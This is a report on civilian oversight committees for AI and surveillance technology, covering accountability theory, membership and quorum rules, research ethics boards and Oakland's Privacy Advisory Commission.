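# Civilian oversight committees for AI systems: who sits on them, how they reach decisions and what they achieve

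## What an oversight committee is and how its rules work

In this report, an oversight committee is a group with a written remit to review another body's decisions about building, buying or using artificial intelligence (AI). That body may be a developer, which builds AI systems, or a deployer, which uses them in its own work. Deployers include police forces with face-recognition cameras and welfare offices that score applications for fraud. City councils, legislatures, police authorities and technology companies have all created oversight committees. Some committees can only advise, others can publish their findings, and a few can reject proposals. How much a committee can do depends partly on seemingly minor rules about how many members must attend, how their votes count, and what happens to a proposal if they reach no decision.

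A civilian member is someone who is not an employee or officer of the body under review. Civilian members can be experts, such as law professors or retired engineers. A lay member represents the public or the people the system affects, and needs no technical or professional expertise. The rules on composition set the number of members, who appoints them, what backgrounds they must have and what disqualifies them. Some committees also have removal protection, which means that members can be removed only for stated reasons. Without it, whoever appointed a member can dismiss them for an unwelcome vote.

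### The committee as a forum

The usual reason for having a committee is accountability, a vague term. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration at Utrecht University, complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

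An oversight committee is a forum in this sense, and the developer or deployer is the actor. Suppose a police department wants to buy face-recognition software. It submits a report on what the software does and how officers will use it, committee members question the officers who wrote the report, and the committee votes. Whether this counts as accountability depends on whether the department may face consequences, which Bovens defines fairly broadly. They can include a fine, a veto or bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices, for example, usually cannot enforce their recommendations and rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister. So an advisory committee, whose decisions the body it oversees may ignore, can still serve as a forum if a city council or the press acts on its findings. A binding committee, whose decisions the body must follow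 by law or contract, does not need that help.

Some measures that organisations present as accountability fall outside the definition. A public register of algorithms makes information available, but nobody in particular has to scrutinise it. A consultation collects views before a decision without obliging the organisation to justify itself afterwards. Bovens was also unsure whether public panels and stakeholder groups qualify, because they often lack the power to judge or sanction. A civilian committee falls somewhere between these panels and the auditors and inspectors he classes as administrative forums.

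Bovens's account does not fit these committees perfectly, because he treats accountability as something that happens after the fact, whereas many oversight committees review a system before anyone buys it or switches it on. He allows for borderline cases, such as ministers who must defend their position to a parliamentary committee before they negotiate in Brussels, and he counts a veto among the possible consequences. Still, a committee that sees only proposals, and never a report on how the system performed, is missing a large part of the accountability relation Bovens describes.

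Researchers on AI governance continue to build on this model. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, adopts it because it makes a designer specify whom an actor answers to, against what standards and with what consequences. *Accountability Capture* (2025) applies the model to algorithms and treats an organisation's records as a basis for the accounts the organisation owes to a forum. A committee's view of a system therefore depends heavily on what the organisation chose to write down.

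Several other arrangements are also called oversight. "Human oversight" often refers to a person who monitors a running system and can intervene. The checklist in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), for example, covers whether humans can pause, override or reverse automated decisions. This person deals with particular outputs and usually works for the deployer, so in Bovens's terms they are part of the actor. A committee can consider whether the deployer should have the system at all.

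An internal review team may do the same work as an oversight committee, but its members answer to the management whose projects they review. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025), for example, recommends that healthcare organisations set up a governance committee to screen proposed uses of AI and monitor systems after deployment. An organisation can have both kinds of body. *SCOR* (2025) notes that the software company SAP has an external advisory board on AI ethics and an internal ethics committee.

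Finally, a regulator gets its powers from statute and oversees a whole industry. It has its own staff and can often impose penalties. A typical example is the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate trade in electricity and gas. But many regulators decide by a vote of a few members, as committees do, so their experience is useful where AI committees have too short a record. The 1977 statute that created FERC also provides an example of removal protection, listing "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" as grounds on which the President may remove a commissioner.

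### Five design choices

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices facing a developer of advanced AI that wants such a committee, grouped under responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. The paper uses "ethics board" for any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, including staff committees. Most of the choices apply equally to a city or a police force.

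A board could advise the directors on strategy, review the release of new models and research, help assess risks, check how the company manages risk in general, interpret its ethical principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues regard release decisions as among the most important points to intervene, since the company can still hold a system back. They also warn that other teams may examine risks less thoroughly if they come to rely on the board's extra review.

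A committee's independence depends largely on its legal structure. An external board is a separate legal entity, and a contract with the company can make its decisions binding, though the worst legal consequence of defying them would be liability for breach of contract. An internal board, made up of employees, gets information more easily and understands the company better, but senior management can disband it, and its members have less protection if they recommend something unwelcome. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept a strong external board, because it would reduce the company's own power. Consistent with this, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later reviewed twelve AI developers and found only one, Anthropic, with a clear additional oversight body outside its board of directors. For public bodies, a legislature can also write a committee's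 powers into law.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special formation committee should often make the first appointments, and they think the board would be more independent if its members then chose their own successors. A company that keeps appointing members can steer the board over time. Poor first choices can also end a board quickly, as with Google's advisory council, which the company closed a week after announcing it. Schuett and colleagues would allow members to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, and never for the substance of their decisions. Most boards, they write, have between 10 and 20 members, though their own examples range from 7 to 22. Larger boards can take on more cases and draw on more varied backgrounds, but they find it harder to reach agreement. A single conflict of interest matters more on a smaller board.

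A board's resources are money, information and access to outside experts. Direct funding gives the company leverage over the board, so Schuett and colleagues prefer an indirect channel, such as a trust that receives several years' money in advance. Getting information is harder, because an external board sees only what is public and what the company decides to share, and managers can leave things out, send them late or bury them in long documents. Schuett and colleagues propose combining several sources and cross-checking them, which takes time that part-time members may not have.

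Schuett and colleagues reason about design options and illustrate them with examples from a handful of boards. They did not measure which designs reduce harm, and they hold that no one design suits every organisation. Decision-making can be analysed more exactly than the other items on their list.

### Whose votes count

Schuett and colleagues expect virtually every board to decide by voting, so each needs a decision rule that states what share of votes passes a motion and which group that share is calculated from. The rule could require more than half, a qualified majority such as 67%, or unanimity. It could also accept a plurality, where the option with the most votes wins even with less than half. The rules also need a quorum, the smallest number of members who must be present for the committee to act validly. A committee with too few members, or too few present, is inquorate, and any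 decision it takes may be void or open to challenge.

Suppose a committee has nine seats, like Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission in California, and a quorum of five. Three seats are vacant, and five of the six serving members come to a meeting. A motion needs three votes if the rule requires a majority of those present, four if it requires a majority of serving members, and five if it requires a majority of all seats, in which case a single dissenter blocks it.

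All these rules exist in American law. FERC decides by a majority of the members present. One New York authority needs "a majority vote of all the members in office", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 273*. New York's general rule for public boards is stricter. According to FindLaw's *Quorum and majority*, both the quorum and the decision require a majority of the "whole number", which is the number of members the board would have if there were no vacancies or disqualifications. So when only a quorum of four is present at one New York school board, its members must act unanimously unless state law provides otherwise, according to the by-law in Tully Schools' *Quorum* (2020).

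Minor rules also change these thresholds. Schuett and colleagues note that a board could limit voting rights to some members, such as those on the relevant subcommittee, or give an outside expert a vote on a particular issue. It could allow abstention always, never or only for some decisions, although members with a conflict of interest must abstain. In the nine-seat example, suppose five members attend and two abstain. If the committee counts its majority from members present, a motion still needs three votes, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If it counts only votes cast, two are enough. A board could forbid proxy voting, in which an absent member asks someone else to vote, or allow it in cases such as illness. A proxy helps with the quorum only if the rules count the absent member as present.

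### How often a quorum fails

Schuett and colleagues warn that if the quorum or the required majority is too high, a board may be unable to adopt certain decisions, which "could bias the board towards inaction".

Assume that each serving member attends a given meeting with probability 0.7, independently of the others. With n members serving, the chance that exactly k attend is the number of ways of choosing k people from n, multiplied by 0.7ᵏ × 0.3ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Adding up these terms from the quorum to n gives the chance that the committee can act. For six serving members and a quorum of five, there are only two terms:

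- exactly five attend: 6 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 0.302
- all six attend: 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.118

The total is 0.42. The same method gives the other figures below, first for a quorum fixed at five and then for a quorum set at a majority of serving members.

| Members serving, of nine seats | Chance of a quorum fixed at five | Chance of a quorum set at a majority of serving members |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% (five needed) |
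| 8 | 81% | 81% (five needed) |
| 7 | 65% | 87% (four needed) |
| 6 | 42% | 74% (four needed) |
| 5 | 17% | 84% (three needed) |

Each member has the same 70% chance of attending in every row, so vacancies alone raise the share of cancelled meetings from one in ten to more than half. Tying the quorum to the number of serving members reverses much of this effect. With six members serving, the committee can also meet when exactly four attend, which has a probability of 15 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3² ≈ 0.324. This raises the chance of a valid meeting from 42% to about 74%.

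Basing the quorum on serving members rather than all seats can let very few people decide for the whole committee. If only five of nine seats are filled, three members make a quorum, and two of them can pass a motion if it needs only a majority of those present. A fixed quorum guards against this, so it is not simply a drafting mistake. A lower quorum also doesn't help if motions need a majority of all seats, because four members could hold a valid meeting but could not produce the five votes required.

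Absences tend to cluster because members share holidays, short notice and sometimes grievances, whereas the calculation treats absences as independent. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, the company that makes the Taser, resigned together. Clustering does not always make a quorum less likely. In the extreme case where members either all come or all stay away, the chance of a quorum is 70% as long as at least five members serve. With independent absences, it is 90% for a full committee and 42% for a committee of six. The calculation also ignores deliberate absences and rescheduling. When six members serve and the quorum is five, any two of them can prevent a meeting by staying at home, whereas in a full committee it would take five. A competent chair will ask who can attend and move the date if necessary.

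### When the committee does not decide

A committee without a quorum cannot act, but the proposal before it may still go ahead, depending on the default rule for when the committee does not decide. One default lets the proposal go ahead after 90 days, in which case the committee loses its say. Another requires the committee's approval, so the overseen body cannot buy or launch even a harmless system until the committee decides. The bias towards inaction that Schuett and colleagues describe is therefore a bias in how the committee behaves, and the overseen body can still act if proposals go ahead by default.

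When proposals take effect by default after a deadline, they can go through without review if the committee fails to reach quorum. Suppose the nine-seat committee meets monthly and proposals take effect after 90 days, so that each proposal gets three meetings, and attendance at one meeting is independent of the next. With every seat filled, the chance that all three meetings lack a quorum is about 0.1%. With three seats vacant, it is nearly 20%. If the committee has those vacancies and meets only once a quarter, each proposal gets one meeting, and the chance that it takes effect without review rises to 58%.

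FERC faced both defaults at once in 2017. A resignation in February left it with two commissioners, one short of a quorum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Loss of Quorum at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2017). New gas pipelines needed the commission's approval, so for six months it could issue no certificates for their construction, as the EIA's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regains ability to certificate natural gas pipelines* (2017) recounts (the EIA is the US government's energy statistics agency). Certain changes to energy rates, by contrast, would take effect automatically if the commission did nothing, and customers would have no refund protection and objectors no right of appeal. Before it lost its quorum, the commission gave its staff authority to prevent this, according to FERC's *Commission Delegates Authority to Staff in Absence of Quorum*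 (2017).

When a committee that enforces rules lacks a quorum, the delay favours anyone who may have broken them. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign finance law, has six seats and needs four members to act. It lost its quorum on May 1, 2025. A year later its chair, Shana Broussard (2026), reported in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* that staff still accepted complaints but the commission could not resolve enforcement cases. Garrett (2025), of the Congressional Research Service, points out that the law stays in force and the commission may enforce it once a quorum returns. But a delay that long can outlast the campaign a complaint is about. On December 7, 2026, Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that a Senate vote expected that evening would restore the quorum, more than nineteen months after its loss.

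Designers of AI oversight committees do not always suit their aims when they choose what happens if the committee reaches no decision. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes that universities create bodies of eight to ten members with the power to veto military uses of AI research. Researchers, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of affected communities would have equal votes. When a university receives a defence grant, the body would have 30 days to decide, and "Failure to reach decision defaults to permission". This default limits delay, which matters because Sahoo and colleagues expect critics to object that vetoes will slow research. But they propose a veto because they think voluntary restraint fails, and this rule would permit a military use whenever the body could not assemble its members.

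The default also affects how hard people will work to fill empty seats. The body being overseen has a reason to press for new appointments only if the committee's silence blocks its proposals. If silence lets them through, a mayor who both runs the department and appoints the committee can avoid review by leaving seats vacant. Those drafting the committee's rules can reduce this temptation by letting members stay on until successors arrive, stopping the 90-day clock while the committee lacks a quorum, or giving its staff temporary power to hold proposals back, as FERC did for rate changes.

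## Research ethics boards: membership and quorum fixed by regulation

With some exemptions, research on people that the US federal government conducts or supports cannot begin until an institutional review board (IRB) approves it. The board checks whether the risks are reasonable and whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to. Congress required IRBs in 1974, two years after an Associated Press article revealed that a government study at Tuskegee had never offered penicillin to African American men with syphilis. The United States has about 2,300 IRBs, mostly at universities, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. That probably makes the IRB the most widely used oversight committee whose membership and quorum are fixed by law. Few IRBs deal mainly with AI, but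 several proposals for reviewing AI borrow from them.

### The composition and quorum rules

The rules are part of the Common Rule, a set of regulations that many federal agencies share. Section 46.107, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR Subtitle A* (2020), requires an IRB to have at least five members with varying backgrounds. At least one must be mainly concerned with scientific matters and at least one with nonscientific matters. At least one must have no affiliation with the institution and no immediate family member who has one. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may give the board information about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board can invite outside experts, who cannot vote.

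Section 46.108 sets the quorum at a majority of the members, including at least one nonscientist. A study needs the approval of a majority of those present. The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and if it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. It must also review many approved studies again at least once a year, and researchers must report unexpected problems to it. An IRB therefore makes binding decisions before a study begins and carries out some of the after-the-fact scrutiny that Bovens regards as central to accountability.

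These minimums are low. On a five-member board, three members make a quorum and two of them can approve a study. Four of the five can be employees of the institution. The unaffiliated member is a civilian member in this report's sense, but the quorum rule does not require that person to attend. If the nonscientist is a lawyer on the university's staff, the board can approve a study with no outsider present. The membership rules also do not specify who appoints members or protect them from removal.

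### How one absence stops a meeting

A board cannot vote without a nonscientist present. *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance for us to be able*, a guide from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences (UAMS), explains that the regulation does not even require the chair to attend, "but we are dead in the water without our nonscientist". Under UAMS's *IRB Policy 3.2 Quorum* (2025), if the nonscientist is absent at any point during a meeting, or if early departures and conflicts of interest leave the board without a majority, it must stop voting until the quorum is restored.

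Suppose a board has nine members, only one of them a nonscientist, and each attends independently with probability 0.7. As in the earlier example, the chance that at least five attend is 90%. The IRB rule requires the nonscientist and at least four of the other eight to attend, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.942, or about 66%. With two nonscientists among the nine, the chance of a quorum rises to 84%, because a meeting of five or more would lack a quorum only if both were absent. A committee that copies this rule should therefore appoint more than one person in the required category, or name alternates who qualify for it.

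An alternate who replaces the nonscientist must also be a nonscientist. In June 2019 the IRB of the New York State Psychiatric Institute began a meeting with a lawyer as its nonscientist. When she left partway through, the board replaced her with an alternate who had a doctorate in biology or pharmacology, then reviewed ten studies in an hour and a quarter. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the board in a warning letter, *New York State Psychiatric Institute IRB* (2024), that under FDA rules, which contain the same quorum requirement, it should not have reviewed or approved the studies. The board explained that it had mixed up its two community members, only one of whom was a nonscientist, and promised to print nonscientists' names in bold on its roster.

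The problem lasted longer at Larkin Community Hospital in Florida. The person the chair named as the board's nonscientist resigned in April 2020, and between then and the following February the board held five meetings attended only by doctors and pharmacists, according to FDA's *Larkin Community Hospital Institutional Review Board* (2023). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the research it funds, treats decisions made without the required quorum as invalid, as a finding in its *Inadequate IRB Records* shows. But someone has to notice the missing quorum first, and FDA inspected the New York board more than three years after the meeting, by which time any harm to participants could already have happened.

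### Evidence on whether the boards work

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress, describes how GAO tested the system by sending a fake study to three independent IRBs, which are private boards that review other organisations' research. Investigators invented a medical device company with no premises except a mailbox, and forged a CV and a medical licence for the researcher. The company's product was a device to help women heal after surgery, with made-up specifications that matched FDA's own examples of "significant risk" devices.

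The first board asked for minor edits, mainly to make the consent form understandable at a fifth-grade reading level. It accepted a false statement that FDA had already cleared the device, which a search of FDA's online database would have exposed. The board then approved the study unanimously, and its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The second board asked for the results of animal tests mentioned in the application, and a board employee later called the study "junk". The third wanted to see the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. It rejected the study unanimously, and one member described it as the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence.

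GAO chose boards whose initial paperwork looked less burdensome, so one approval out of three does not indicate how often boards in general fail. But the test shows that boards under the same membership and voting rules can differ greatly in how carefully they read an application. The board that approved the device later agreed to take no new FDA-regulated studies, and eventually closed.

GAO also created a fictitious IRB, advertised it with the slogan "Fast Approval!" and registered it with HHS through an online form. A real company then asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. Registration requires the names and qualifications of a board's members, but HHS did not check that those people existed or were qualified. Three employees handled about 300 registrations a month, along with a similar number of applications from research institutions.

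Fourteen years later, GAO found that federal inspections were still infrequent. The HHS office responsible for research protections aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, while FDA averaged 133. These inspections check whether boards follow the regulations. Neither agency had assessed how well the boards protect people, although official bodies had recommended doing so since 1998.

It is hard to measure how much a board contributes to participants' safety, because researchers have no validated measure of protection and safety also depends on the investigator, the sponsor and the research staff. Experts suggested indirect tests to GAO, such as giving boards mock studies to see whether they spot the ethical problems, much as the undercover investigators had done. HHS agreed to consult on the question and held several meetings. GAO has since closed its recommendation to do so as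 implemented, although HHS adopted no new way to measure effectiveness. In December 2025 HHS reported that staff cuts were slowing its work on inspections.

Other researchers recorded 104 board reviews at ten large medical institutions. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, a critique of the system, reports that boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews but did not compare risks with benefits in half of them. Where a study carried more than minimal risk, boards did not address ways to reduce it in 21% of reviews. Members may have considered these points before the meeting, so the recordings could understate their work. Still, boards seem to spend much of their meeting time on the consent form, which is the easiest part of an application to edit.

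### How lay and unaffiliated members take part

The law can require a nonscientist to attend without ensuring that the other members listen. For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) taped 17 meetings that unaffiliated members attended. These members seldom served as the primary reviewer, who takes the lead on a study, and were hesitant about the role. They contributed much more when discussing studies they had not been assigned, and focused on what the consent form disclosed. Lidz and colleagues concluded that unaffiliated members offered a nonscientific view more than they represented the community.

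Boards are unsure whom their community members should represent. For *Institutional Review Board Community Members* (2012), Klitzman interviewed 46 people, mostly chairs and administrators. One chair valued the contributions of two community members, a malpractice lawyer and a retired director of research, but doubted that either was the kind of member the rule intended. Another chair was pleased that ministers on the board had promoted studies in their churches, which Klitzman considered a possible conflict of interest.

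Some of these members also find the meetings uncomfortable. Klitzman cites a survey by Sengupta and Lo of 32 nonscientific and unaffiliated members, most of them with advanced degrees, in which 88% had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the board's scientists. But the 28 nonscientists on boards at the National Institutes of Health said they contributed actively and that others listened, according to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research in the United States*. Both groups are small and described their own experience, so the difference may reflect how particular boards treat their members.

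Most members also often say little. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues studied meetings at eight leading medical centres and found that chairs and primary reviewers contributed substantially while the others added little. They suggest that smaller boards might do the work equally well, but they did not test whether the decisions would be as good. Smaller boards could save time, but they would have less room for lay members.

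*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) examined 38 studies from around the world and found little evidence on which mix of members and training works best. In one of those studies, nonscientists on ethics boards saw themselves as lacking expertise, whereas members of community advisory boards saw themselves as experts on their own communities. This suggests that an AI committee might get more from a lay member if it appointed that person for what they know, such as how a benefits office treats claimants, rather than for being a nonspecialist.

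### Slow boards and protected institutions

Critics complain that IRBs slow research down and protect the institution more than the participants. The attention to consent forms fits the second complaint, since a signed form helps a university's lawyers whether or not the participant understood it. The rule on conflicts of interest covers a member's stake in a particular study, but a member who works for the institution may also know that it wants the grant. *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research* cites a 2023 *Nature Medicine* article in which Green and Rosenfeld called conflicts of interest on these boards a threat to ethical research.

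The reply is that a university also has reason to avoid injuring participants, so their interests often coincide. An independent board reduces the institution's influence, but it depends on clients who can take their studies elsewhere. Independent boards reviewed 25% of research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, according to GAO, and some policymakers worry that these boards put revenue first. To reduce delay, the regulations allow a quicker procedure for some studies, and since 2020 a single board has reviewed most HHS-supported projects that involve several institutions. Faster review has risks, though, since the board that approved GAO's device advertised its speed.

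Critics also disagree about what a board's job is, which makes it harder to judge boards fairly. *Reimagining Human Research Protections* objects that boards interfere with research design. Kusterbeck (2025), in *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit*, reports on research by Michael Wilkes and colleagues, who start from the view that boards must judge a study's scientific quality because a badly designed trial exposes people to risk for nothing.

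### Why most AI deployment falls outside

An IRB can review a clinical trial of an AI diagnostic device or a federally funded experiment in which people use a chatbot, but most uses of AI are neither. The Common Rule applies to research that federal agencies conduct or support, and FDA's rules apply to trials of products such as drugs and medical devices. A company that tests a new recommendation system on its customers with its own money is generally outside both sets of rules.

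Public funding alone would not bring a system within the rules, because they cover only research. Section 46.102 defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a police force that switches on face-recognition cameras is usually trying to find suspects. A hospital may need a separate committee to review an AI tool in routine use. Even when an IRB reviews AI research, section 46.111 directs it not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the results, such as effects on public policy. A board could therefore protect the volunteers whose faces train a recognition system without considering the people the police later scan.

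The gap attracted wide attention in 2014, when Facebook and academic co-authors published an experiment that had altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' news feeds. One author worked at Cornell University, but Cornell's IRB decided the study fell outside its programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes.

### Attempts to carry the model over

A year earlier, *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (Calo, 2013) had proposed a way to review such experiments. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, pointed out that academic researchers must justify an experiment on people to a board in advance, while companies that experiment on their customers need not. He suggested drawing up ethical principles for research on consumers and having each company that does such research on a large scale set up a small internal committee to apply them. Calo called this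 a thought experiment. Because the members would be employees, his boards would lack even the one outsider that an IRB must have. After the Facebook controversy, Polonetsky, Tene and Jerome developed the idea in a paper on data research outside universities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Beyond the Common Rule*.

*ESR* (2021) describes Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which covers the effects on society that IRBs leave out. Researchers funded by a major AI grant programme at the university receive no money until they complete the review. Applicants describe the risks their project could pose to society and how they would reduce them, and a panel of academics from different disciplines responds. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Its most common concerns were harms to minority groups, the involvement of affected people, possible misuse and unrepresentative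 data.

In a survey of researchers who had been through the review, 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit future projects to it. These results are encouraging for a process that withholds money, but they reflect researchers' opinions and don't show that the design changes made projects safer. The panellists were Stanford faculty, so the process broadened the expertise applied to a project without giving outsiders a say. The review also takes place when researchers are seeking a grant, often years before anyone decides whether to use the resulting system.

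AI conferences review work at the end of the research process, just before publication. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). In 2023 the organisers of ICLR, another conference, screened 190 papers that reviewers had flagged. Earlier studies looked at single rounds of review or at ethical practice in general, so they could not show whether ethics reviews changed the research.

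The university veto body that Sahoo and colleagues proposed is closer to an IRB, but its failure to decide would count as permission, whereas a study has to wait while an IRB lacks a quorum.

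## Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission

The Privacy Advisory Commission in Oakland, California, is a group of unpaid civilians who review technology that IRBs seldom see, such as police cameras and the software that searches their recordings. It advises the city council, which makes the final decision. Brian Hofer, who chaired the commission for several years, told the government technology magazine GovTech that it was the first of its kind in any US city. The commission's rules and agendas are public, so anyone can compare its advice with what the council did.

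### From a surveillance centre to a permanent commission

The commission grew out of a dispute over a surveillance network that began as port security. In 2008, according to the public broadcaster KQED, the Port of Oakland received a grant to protect it from terrorism. By 2013 the city was quietly planning to extend the port's network to the streets through a hub called the Domain Awareness Center. According to the local news site The Oaklandside, the hub would have combined licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors, face-recognition software and more than 700 cameras, including some in schools and public housing.

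Residents, activists and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected, around the time Edward Snowden was revealing how much data US intelligence agencies collected. The council limited the centre to the port and airport and asked a temporary citizens' committee to write a privacy policy for it. In January 2016, with no votes against, the council created a permanent commission to advise on any city technology that collects or stores data about citizens.

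One of the commission's first tasks was to draft a law on surveillance equipment. The council passed such a law, the *Surveillance and Community Safety Ordinance* (2018), two years later. Davis, Berkeley and Santa Clara County already had similar local controls, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies*.

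### Who sits on the commission

The membership rules are in Ordinance 13349, the Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Establishing the Privacy Advisory Commission* (2015). The commission has nine unpaid members, at least six of whom must live in Oakland. The mayor appoints them for three-year terms, and five of the eight council members must vote to confirm each appointment. Elected officials cannot serve, nor can anyone with a job or financial interest in an organisation that sells surveillance equipment or profits from the commission's decisions.

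The ordinance lists five backgrounds:

- a lawyer, scholar or activist with expertise in privacy or civil rights
- a past or present law enforcement officer who has worked with surveillance equipment
- an auditor or certified public accountant
- a hardware, software or encryption security professional
- someone with experience of working for government transparency

No more than two members should come from any one category, and each category should have at least one "to the extent possible", so the mayor can leave a category empty. All nine members must also have shown an interest in privacy rights through their work, civic participation or advocacy. This makes the commission informed, but people who want more cameras could fairly object that it starts out sympathetic to one side. The ordinance doesn't reserve a seat for a lay member, such as a resident of a neighbourhood that the police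 watch closely. It also doesn't exclude city employees, so a serving Oakland officer could apparently fill the law enforcement seat.

Five members make a quorum, regardless of vacancies, and a majority of those present can pass a motion, so three votes can be enough. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Bylaws* repeat this rule in one article, but another article counts only members "present and voting", which means an abstention no longer works as a vote against. The ordinance overrides the bylaws where they conflict, so the stricter rule, a majority of all members present, should apply. If fewer than five members arrive within 30 minutes, the chair may cancel the meeting or let those present talk without taking official action.

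Several rules are meant to keep seats occupied. A member whose term has ended can stay for up to a year until a replacement arrives. If the mayor doesn't propose anyone within 90 days of a vacancy, the council may fill the seat. The 90 days start when a term ends, even if the old member stays on, but nobody has to act when they are up. The District 5 seat was empty in the commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* for May 2025 and again in its *Regular Meeting Agenda* for September 2025, by which time District 1 had no representative either.

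The council can remove a member only for cause, after a hearing, and with at least six votes. This strongly protects members during a term, but not when they seek reappointment. A privacy commissioner can serve up to three consecutive terms, and so may need the mayor's and council's approval twice more after the first appointment. In 2025 the council declined to reappoint two members of the city's separate Police Commission, although a selection panel had twice voted unanimously to keep them, according to Oakland North's *City council accused of undermining police commission in letter* (2025).

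### How a review proceeds

The 2018 law became chapter 9.64 of the municipal code, which the council revised in 2021 through the *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64*. The chapter covers all kinds of surveillance technology, including thermal cameras and software that monitors social media.

A review begins when city staff notify the commission's chair, which they must do before applying for a grant or inviting proposals from suppliers. The chair puts the plan on the next agenda. Staff then submit two documents, the first of which is an impact report. It explains how the technology works, where staff might use it, what it costs, how it has performed elsewhere and what alternatives staff considered. It must also list the data sources and any algorithm involved, and assess whether the technology has been used in a way that is discriminatory or "biased via algorithm".

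The second document is a legally enforceable use policy. It sets out who may use the technology and for what purposes, how long the city keeps the data, who else can see it, and how the city will check compliance.

The commission recommends that the council adopt, modify or reject the use policy. The council must consider this recommendation before it votes in public. To approve the technology, it must also find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil liberties, and that no alternative that costs less or affects civil rights less would work as well.

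Every year after that, staff must report on how they used the technology, including data sharing, complaints, audits, security breaches and crime statistics. The commission gives its advice, and the council decides again whether the benefits outweigh the costs. If it decides they do not, staff must stop using the technology. The annual report gives the commission the later review of a system's performance that Bovens's account of accountability requires, but it can arrive late. The commission's November agenda included a police report on a data system called CrimeTracer that covered 2024 and was dated May 2025 (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2025).

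Each stage has its own default rule:

| What staff bring to the commission | What the commission can recommend | What happens if it makes no recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A plan to seek funds or proposals | Proceed, modify or object | Staff may proceed and seek council approval |
| Impact report and use policy for new technology | Adopt, modify or reject the policy | After 90 days, staff may go to the council |
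| The same documents for technology already in use | Advice to the council on the policy | After 90 days, staff may go to the council, but use must stop if the council has not approved it within four meetings |
| Annual report | Continue, stop or modify the policy | After 90 days, staff may take the report to the council |

The commission meets monthly. If it lacks a quorum throughout the 90 days, the council can approve the technology without the commission's advice. This default is milder than automatic approval, because elected council members still have to vote in public.

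Read literally, the chapter oddly puts technology the city had before the ordinance at greater risk when the commission makes no recommendation than when it recommends rejection. The requirement to stop using the technology after four council meetings applies when the commission has made no recommendation. If the commission recommends rejection and the council then fails to vote, another clause lets the city keep using the technology.

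Staff can bypass the process temporarily in an emergency or at an event with at least 10,000 people, but must report it to the commission afterwards. The chapter also lets anyone ask a court to enforce its rules, so the advisory commission does not depend entirely on the council to enforce what it helped to write. People the city has surveilled in violation of the rules can claim at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater.

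### Early successes and missing records

At the commission's second meeting, in 2016, a deputy police chief explained publicly for the first time how the department used cell-site simulators, which imitate a phone mast to locate nearby phones. The police had used them since 2006. The commission drafted a policy requiring warrants and yearly reports, and the council adopted it. When the commission looked into police assistance at a 2017 raid by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), it uncovered a little-known agreement with the agency, and the council later ended that agreement.

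In 2019 Oakland became the third US city to ban face recognition, according to The Oaklandside. An amending ordinance extended the ban to software that identifies people at a distance by other characteristics, such as their voice or the way they walk. It also banned predictive policing, in which algorithms forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved.

Licence-plate readers proved harder to control. By 2021 Oakland police had 35 of them on patrol cars, and they fed a database that officers could search long after a crime. The department's policy was to delete the data after six months, but it kept the data for two years. It also gave the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) more access than the policy allowed.

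Hofer had been asking for records on the readers since 2019. Although he chaired an official city commission, the department told him to file a public records request and then did not give him everything he asked for. Chapter 9.64 requires departments to submit reports, but it gives the commission no power to inspect files or summon witnesses.

In February 2021 the commission recommended that the police suspend use of the readers for two years. The council's Public Safety Committee instead told the police to produce the missing documents. In August the department presented reports for 2019 and 2020 and admitted that it had completed no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018.

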